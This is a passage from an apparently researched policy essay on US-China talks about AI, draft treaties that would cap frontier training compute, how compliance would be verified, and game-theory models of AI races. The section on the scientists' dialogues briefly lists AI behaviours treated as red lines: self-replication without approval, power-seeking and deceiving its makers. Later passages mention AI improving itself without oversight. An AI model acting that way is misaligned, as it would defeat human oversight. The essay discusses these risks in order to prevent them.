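Neither government mentioned such an agreement in the written statements it released after the talks. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent said, but it is one president's general appeal and does not mention the armed forces.

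| Commitment | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use, November 2024 | Written summary of the meeting | Written summary of the meeting |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | White House fact sheet | Official list of outcomes |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's remarks | Absent from the official account |
| Humans involved in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's television interview | Absent from the official account |

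Even if we take Bessent at his word, he described two different rules. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start an operation, after which thousands of drones could choose their own targets. The second rule fits American policy better, since US diplomats in Geneva were still resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons on the day of the interview. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

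The presidents may have agreed on the principle but their officials had no time to negotiate a text, or Bessent may have made a friendly conversation sound like a commitment. Either way, a later president could deny that the agreement existed, which would be much harder with the Lima understanding.

On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict his remark about joint guardrails, because a government can reject rules made by an international body and still make a deal with one rival. Trump has generally preferred such deals, but he has not said what a deal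 with China on AI would contain.

### The contest over chips

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to close a gap in its controls on advanced AI chips. Washington already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in data centres in other countries. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

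China has also been restricting the chip trade. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. In July an American official said very few had been delivered, and Stan reported in September that Chinese customs were still blocking them. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build up its own chip industry. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that tighter American controls will only speed up that industry's growth.

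Bessent insisted that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding on military decisions. The claim has some merit, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while building new missiles. But chips are harder to separate from AI safety than grain or steel would be, because any limit on training compute would have to cover the same chips that the United States already keeps from China. Chinese officials could easily see such a limit as a way to make the American lead permanent. Thorbecke notes that before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety discussions might become another attempt to contain the country.

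American officials have their own reasons to distrust China. Bessent said that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If each government believes its own lead keeps it safe, neither will want to slow down first.

### China's own organisation

Twenty-nine non-Western countries have signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives China a forum that does not depend on American agreement. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and China launched it there a year later, with Pakistan among the founding members. If its founding agreement works like most such agreements, the signatories still have to ratify it.

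The organisation mainly promises access to AI. Roytburg writes that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, so China has something to offer immediately. Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology", plainly a complaint about American chip controls.

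Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, regard this diplomacy as a threat to the American position. The organisation could help China sell its technology, but its effect on frontier safety is less clear, because China has not offered to put its own developers under the organisation's supervision. If the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, a group of 29 countries that trust Beijing might help spread it. Until then, the organisation mostly brings together countries that were not racing each other.

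### The scientists' channel

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further in unofficial meetings. Russell helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Participants have included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu.

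In Beijing they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross. Developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their makers, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Venice statement, which Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints, asked governments for three things:

- An international body of national AI safety authorities. It would make sure that states register advanced models, require disclosure from developers and set tripwires. Later it might oversee verification, and members could shut out of their markets those who broke the rules.
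- A duty on developers to show their own government that a system will not cross a red line. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the chance of harm is low, and a state could require independent experts to approve this before training continued.
- Independent research on safety and verification, with funding that would eventually equal a third of all spending on AI research and development.

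The safety case is the most demanding of these. Under the promises companies made in Seoul, each company judges for itself whether its model is safe enough. Under the Venice scheme, outsiders could decide that it is not, even during training, when the Council of Europe's convention does not yet apply. At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

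The two governments have taken up only one of these proposals, incident reporting, and only between themselves. They have not agreed to register models, share test results or fund joint work on verification. The scientists suggested several verification methods, including hardware built into AI chips that would record or restrict how people use them. The split in the chip trade makes that method harder to apply, because if Chinese companies train their models on Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to trust hardware designed and made in China.

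Gardels compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing several treaties, including the partial test ban of 1963. Gardels is not neutral, because his magazine belongs to the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, but the comparison is fair. Pugwash scientists gave officials ideas that had already survived criticism from the other side, and the AI scientists have now done some of the same work. But they have less influence over the technology than the physicists had, because private companies build most frontier models and can ignore academics who object, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes and depended on their scientists.

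In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an interview on The Trajectory podcast, Russell suggests that countries begin with principles they already share and then take on harder subjects. The American and Chinese governments have roughly followed that advice so far, but have not yet reached the harder subjects.

### Do limited talks help?

The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from talks on AI without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Thorbecke would consider talks successful if each country learned what the other feared and what it was doing about it, so that they stopped using suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Developers often say they cannot slow down because of China, but they know too little about Chinese laboratories to support that argument.

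The nuclear hotline is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to it in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 and had draft texts to work from. The American and Chinese governments have no draft agreement on AI that better communication could help them finish sooner.

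Critics can answer that talks let both presidents look responsible without giving anything up. Xi can visit the White House and call for human control of AI while Chinese companies keep advancing rapidly. Trump can mention the talks to voters who worry about AI and still use competition with China as an argument against proposed AI laws. After the 2024 talks in Geneva, each government could say it was discussing the risks with the other, but they held no more talks for two years, while their companies released far stronger models.

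This criticism would be more convincing if the talks had displaced something better. Trump opposed AI regulation before the dialogue started, and China had offered no limit on its own developers, so cancelling the meetings would probably not have produced a treaty. The greater risk is that if governments later come under real pressure to act, they could use a dialogue with no deadline to delay acting.

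A more immediate weakness is that the officials leading the talks also negotiate over tariffs. Thorbecke argues that the talks must stay apart from the economic contest, because existential risks should not become bargaining chips. In 2024 diplomats and national security officials led the delegations, but in 2026 the leading figures are Bessent and He. They meet often and have their presidents' confidence, which probably helped them agree on the incident channel quickly. But either side could now hold back safety talks to gain something on trade, or suspend them in anger over semiconductors.

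The incident channel still seems worth having, because both countries gain from avoiding a war over a runaway program, whatever they think of each other, but it does nothing to prevent such an accident. Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put Bessent's military agreement in writing and decide what counts as an incident.

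## Proposals for a binding limit on frontier AI

Some campaigners and researchers want to go beyond an incident channel to a treaty that would stop anyone from training the most dangerous models. No state has adopted such a treaty, and no government appears to have formally proposed one. But several detailed drafts now exist, unlike when Tegmark, Russell and Ord wrote their books.

### Three campaigns

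In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tegmark and Russell signed, as did Bengio, Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments imposed no moratorium either, though the letter probably helped put extreme risks on their agenda in time for the Bletchley summit.

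Signing the letter was a change of position for Russell, who had written in 2019 that nobody had suggested a plausible form for a rule to curtail AI research. The letter did not really offer one, because nobody can easily tell before training a model whether it will be more powerful than GPT-4.

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Tegmark, Russell, both co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The director of Russell's research centre at Berkeley helped to organise the call. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as an organisation.

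A red line in this sense is a ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. The organisers' examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing hacking agents that nobody controls. They endorse no specific list and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign but gave governments no text to negotiate. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not begun negotiating such an agreement. The United States and China had already accepted the example about nuclear weapons ten months before the campaign began.

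In October 2025, Tegmark's institute organised a shorter and more drastic statement. Its signatories, who included Russell and soon numbered in the tens of thousands, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement didn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how to enforce the prohibition.

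#### How governments responded

Many leaders discussed AI at the UN in September 2026, but those who wanted more oversight asked for frameworks and standards. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), Guterres proposed work on a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Macron wanted every region to be able to audit the models it uses, but accepted that a race to build frontier models had begun. Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

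*AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, urged the Security Council to establish safeguards. Britain backed global standards, but the two American companies were asking for more than the US government would accept. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the director of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

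Britain supports standards but not a prohibition. That same month, more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a superintelligence ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

### Three draft treaties

Most proposals would limit training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and an inspector can estimate compute use from the number of chips and how long they ran. A compute limit may therefore now be the plausible form for a rule that Russell discussed, although the three drafts below use it very differently.

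In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023), then at the London AI company Conjecture, proposed that states prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers of systems above 10²¹ would have to follow safety rules, such as independent audits and protection against theft. States would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they needed. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) still calls for a ban and urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

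*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The lowest training-compute threshold it found was Miotti's 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI had suggested 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times as high. Under the recommended treaty, AI safety institutes would choose the threshold and test every model above it during training. Governments would have to pause a model's development if the institutes judged its risks unacceptable.

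The longest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what the prohibition in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

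| Clause | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴, regulation above 10²¹ | Testing above a level that the institutes would set | Ban above 10²⁴, approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Who decides | Member states at yearly meetings, until they create an agency | AI safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto |
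| Checks on chips and training | States report their own hardware and negotiate inspections later | Tests during training, reports from cloud companies, inspections | Chips in declared sites under constant monitoring, with inspectors from both countries |
| Penalty | None set, but states report suspected violators to the UN Security Council | None set, but each state must enforce a pause | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force |
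| Non-members | No special rules | No fixed rules, but trade and shared benefits could attract them | No purchases of AI chips or the machines that make them, and the same threat of force |

A university that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations could do so under Miotti's treaty if it followed its own country's safety rules. Under the conditional treaty, it would face no special requirements unless the institutes had set their threshold lower than that. Under the third draft, it would have to submit its training code and data for review, get written approval for the run from both American and Chinese inspectors, and use only training methods on an approved list. Miotti's treaty and the third draft would normally forbid a company from training a model with 10²⁶ operations, while the conditional treaty would allow it if the institutes were satisfied.

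#### Details that change the effect

Miotti's text prohibits the "possession and use" of systems above the cap as well as their development. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so governments would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people already used. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models. Anyone can download many of these, so a recall would fail. Instead, the draft limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations.

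Miotti also counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now train mostly with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its training counted. The third draft closes this gap by counting operations in two ways and using the higher total.

The conditional treaty relies on institutes being able to tell whether a model is too dangerous, but Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Depending on how cautious an institute is, it could therefore pause almost every new model or none. Because the network of institutes has no Chinese member, the two countries that matter most would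 also first have to agree on whose judgement to trust.

The conditional treaty would be much easier for governments to accept than the other two proposals, because they could join without believing that the next model will be dangerous. It also builds on tests that some institutes already run.

#### From chips to operations

Inspectors cannot see operations directly, so Scher and colleagues would also limit how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites. The limit is equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, an unmonitored cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

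Member states would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared sites. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training a model requires much faster connections than running one. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards.

This is feasible largely because so few companies make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But China, which does not recognise Taiwan as a state, would hardly accept it as an ordinary member of the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency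 inspect its nuclear facilities without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three times. If efficiency multiplies by *g* each year, a training run at the cap after *t* years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ operations when the treaty began. With sixfold progress, that is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations after two years.

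| Years after the treaty begins | What a run at 10²⁴ equals, with threefold progress | What it equals, with sixfold progress | Cap needed to prevent any gain, with sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years of sixfold annual progress, the cap would have to be lower than the level at which monitoring begins under Scher and colleagues' proposal. Sixteen unmonitored chips could complete a training run at that cap in less than four days, so the treaty would need to cover much smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers.

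The table probably exaggerates what would happen under a working treaty. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting chips should slow algorithmic progress too. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones.

Still, recent evidence makes the problem look more serious. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute. Kaplan nonetheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

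backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for treaties that rely on checking compute. That is partly right. A run of 10²⁶ operations would exceed the cap in two of the drafts a hundred times over, so a developer could not have trained such a model legally under either. But at sixfold progress the gap would close in about two and a half years, and at threefold progress in just over four.

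#### How the drafts respond

Miotti's treaty requires governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and says they will need to lower it over time. The conditional treaty leaves revisions to the institutes, which could act more often. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues cite would update thresholds every couple of months.

Scher and colleagues go furthest, because they think a falling cap would not be enough. Progress is sometimes sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, a gain that would normally take roughly two years. The group would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about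 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. As a precedent they cite American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated some information as secret from the moment anyone discovers it.

In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the cap at once, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. None of the three drafts lowers the cap automatically, so if governments cannot agree, the cap becomes weaker each year. Drafters could reverse this by adding a yearly cut that takes effect unless the parties vote to stop it.

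Another idea is to limit the results of training instead of the compute. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. They would promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. More efficient algorithms would not help a company evade such a limit, because its model would reach the same loss with less compute. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and supported work on shared measures, but warned that limits based on loss have drawbacks. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. An inspector also can't estimate it from a building's electricity use, as is possible with compute. Pachocki also proposed promises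 by individual companies, much like those they made in Seoul, rather than a treaty.

### The rules that already bind developers

Some binding rules on frontier models exist, but they cover particular markets and do not cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must then assess and reduce the dangers. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model, so by Kaplan's account most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. China requires companies to register many AI services before offering them to the public. The EU's law covers 27 countries, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training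 a model it keeps out of the European market. The EU, California and China can also each change their rules on their own. The Council of Europe's convention would bind states across several continents, but it largely exempts research and development.

### Objections to a limit

A government could sign a treaty and keep training in secret. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are very hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so the largest violations would be the easiest to detect. This is a fairly good answer to secret training as long as dangerous models need huge clusters. The ban on algorithm research matters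 so much to the plan because better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed.

Their rules for surprise inspections are less convincing. Every member of the coalition's executive council, at first just the United States and China, must agree to an inspection, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council votes to stop it. The drafters expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, but those agencies might disagree about what a suspicious building contains.

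Under the proposed treaty, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre if milder measures had failed and they had credible evidence that its owners were trying to build superintelligence. The drafters cite the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But neither the United States nor China could safely bomb the other, so the threat of force would mainly apply to weaker countries. The drafters concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

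#### What the world would give up

A long halt would also delay useful inventions. Scher and colleagues accept this, and expect costs to industry and financial markets as well. They reply that people could keep using existing models, and that their coalition could approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Their main argument is that the risk is too high. Many experts, they write, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, and no government would tolerate such odds from a nuclear power station. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could reasonably reject the halt. The conditional treaty suits people who are unsure, because it stops only models that testers find too dangerous, but it will protect people only if the tests work.

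Governments could also abuse the powers they would need to enforce a halt. The third draft would have them track researchers' jobs and place foreign auditors inside some organisations, and China, one of the two countries in charge, is a one-party state. This could lead to something like Tegmark's "1984" future, in which a surveillance state enforces a ban on AI research. The drafters answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, possibly in the hands of fewer than ten people, and they suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but it doesn't address the weak position of the treaty's other members, who could attend review conferences but not vote on amendments. The United States and China could change the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves.

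American officials would probably object most to losing their country's lead. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They think the lead is worth little, because the United States could pause for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and because a superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger its makers as much as their rivals. China might worry instead that a limit on chips and research would leave it permanently behind. Even if inspectors could verify that both countries had stopped, an American president would still have to be persuaded that stopping was worthwhile.

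Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their plan. They suggest moving towards it in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building, and the new incident channel could count as a small first step. But delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. When they wrote their draft, they thought existing models could not do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. Models have become much more capable since then, and Kaplan's article is about avoiding a future in which AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. If today's models can already speed up AI research substantially, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder.

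## Whether the books' argument for cooperation holds

Tegmark, Russell and Ord all argue that a careless race endangers everyone, including the winner, so rivals have reason to cooperate. Sceptics reply that each country still does best by racing, whatever the others do. Mathematical models of such races can support either view, depending largely on how dangerous each rival thinks the race is and how well it can see what the other is doing.

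### Teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published six years before *Human Compatible*, presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

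Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so teams settle at that level of safety, or at complete safety if the figure exceeds 1. Teams are therefore less cautious when there are more rivals or more enmity between them.

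The table applies the model's formulas to four cases. A higher *µ* means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
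| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the modellers. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. If it were more cautious, the runner-up would drop its precautions and overtake it. Two teams that discover they are level will abandon nearly all their precautions. With less enmity between teams, though, full openness can be safer than letting each team know only its own strength, as in the third row.

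#### Does openness help?

This result is awkward for diplomats, who usually treat openness as a first step. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems are.

In the 2013 model, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. Rivals who learn each other's strength may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut precautions to get ahead. If luck plays a large part, the tendency to relax is stronger, and public knowledge of each side's strength is safer than private knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous only when small leads nearly always decide the race.

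The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, shows the harm that can come from not knowing a rival's progress. American scientists hurried partly because they feared a German bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help if he had known that Germany would fail. American and Chinese AI developers are closer than the two bomb programmes turned out to be, perhaps six months apart, so learning the exact gap might make them less careful. Nobody knows how much luck would matter in a race to superintelligence.

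### Two states deciding whether to race

Teams in these models have already decided to race. The example below, with numbers invented for illustration, asks whether two states would start.

If both states hold back, each gets 6. If only one races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of getting the 10, so its expected payoff is 5. In a catastrophe, each state loses 100, whoever caused it. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and assume for now that *p* is the same whether one state races or both do.

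A state that races alone expects a payoff of 10 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, or 10 − 110*p*. This exceeds the 6 it gets from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 4/110, about 3.6 per cent. If *p* is higher, neither state wants to be the only one racing.

But suppose the other side is already racing. A state that stays out expects a payoff of −100*p*, and one that joins expects 5 − 105*p*. Joining is better by 5 − 5*p*, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Staying out would not prevent the catastrophe, and it would give up the chance of winning the prize.

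| Chance of catastrophe | Racing alone | Both racing | Left behind | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 3.95 | −1 | No level is enough |
| 5% | 4.5 | −0.25 | −5 | 76% |
| 10% | −1 | −5.5 | −10 | 39% |
| 20% | −12 | −16 | −20 | 18% |

At a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing though both would be better off if neither raced. At 5 per cent or more, they face what *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, puts the switch between the two dilemmas at a 10 per cent risk if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that an ageing leader might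 value winning far more than these ratios imply, since superintelligence could mean a much longer life.

The last column of the table shows why shared beliefs and verification both matter. If one government puts the risk at 10 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the second will race whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, will reluctantly race too, because −5.5 is better than −10. When both governments think the race is dangerous, they need less trust the higher they put the risk. But if both put it at 5 per cent, each must still be at least 76 per cent sure that the other will hold back, and the United States and China would find it hard to be that sure without inspections.

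#### Russell's minus infinity

Russell put the payoff of a race at minus infinity, but a large finite loss is enough to make mutual restraint attractive. If the loss from a catastrophe is *C* instead of 100, racing alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below 4/(10 + *C*), so a loss of 10,000 lowers the threshold to 0.04 per cent. The infinite figure also doesn't solve the trust problem, because a state whose rival is racing then expects minus infinity whether or not it joins the race. His argument gives two governments a good reason to want an agreement, but it gives neither a reason to hold back alone.

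The assumption that a second racer adds no danger favours racing, however, because in the 2013 model competition makes teams careless. If one racer brings a risk of 10 per cent, a second state would be worse off joining if that raised the risk above 14.3 per cent. A frightened state might then hold back even while its rival raced.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model and also finds a region where both states fear losing control enough to pause without needing to trust each other. In another region, the leader pauses and the laggard races on, hoping to overtake. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards are tempted to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and they also reacted to their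 opponent's last move.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at Tegmark's institute, argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of AI is rising. Their evidence comes largely from scientists' statements and opinion polls, but the players in their model are governments, whose fears are harder to measure.

### Watching a rival stop

A state in a trust dilemma needs to know whether its rival is keeping its word, which is different from knowing the rival's strength. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that would each stop racing if the other did, and suggest that the model may also fit countries. If each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, because the company that stops first loses too much ground before the other follows.

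When trust is moderate, faster detection of a rival's stop can at first make cooperation less likely. A company that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection reliably helps only when it is fast enough. When trust is very low, the companies always race to disaster. In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that restraint is harder to sustain when companies keep new capabilities secret until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

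*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that an agreement may weaken over time even if both sides obey it. Gan imagines a follower six months behind the leader, which initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, there is less to pick up, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in under six months, leaving the leader less time to detect cheating and respond.

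In Gan's main example, monitoring closely enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and are not a forecast, but they are a good reason to limit the supply of chips as well as training, as one of the draft treaties would, and to develop cheap inspection methods before anyone needs them.

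### Four precedents

Rivals have agreed to control dangerous technologies before, with mixed results.

| Agreement | From first draft or talks to entry into force | How parties check compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Presented June 1946, never adopted | An international authority would have run and inspected atomic plants | The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949 |
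| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to March 1970 | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material | Most states joined; India, Israel and Pakistan did not, and North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 to March 1975 | No inspections | The Soviet Union kept a huge secret programme |
| New START | Spring 2009 to February 2011 | Up to 18 inspections a year for each side, and exchanges of data | Expired February 2026 |

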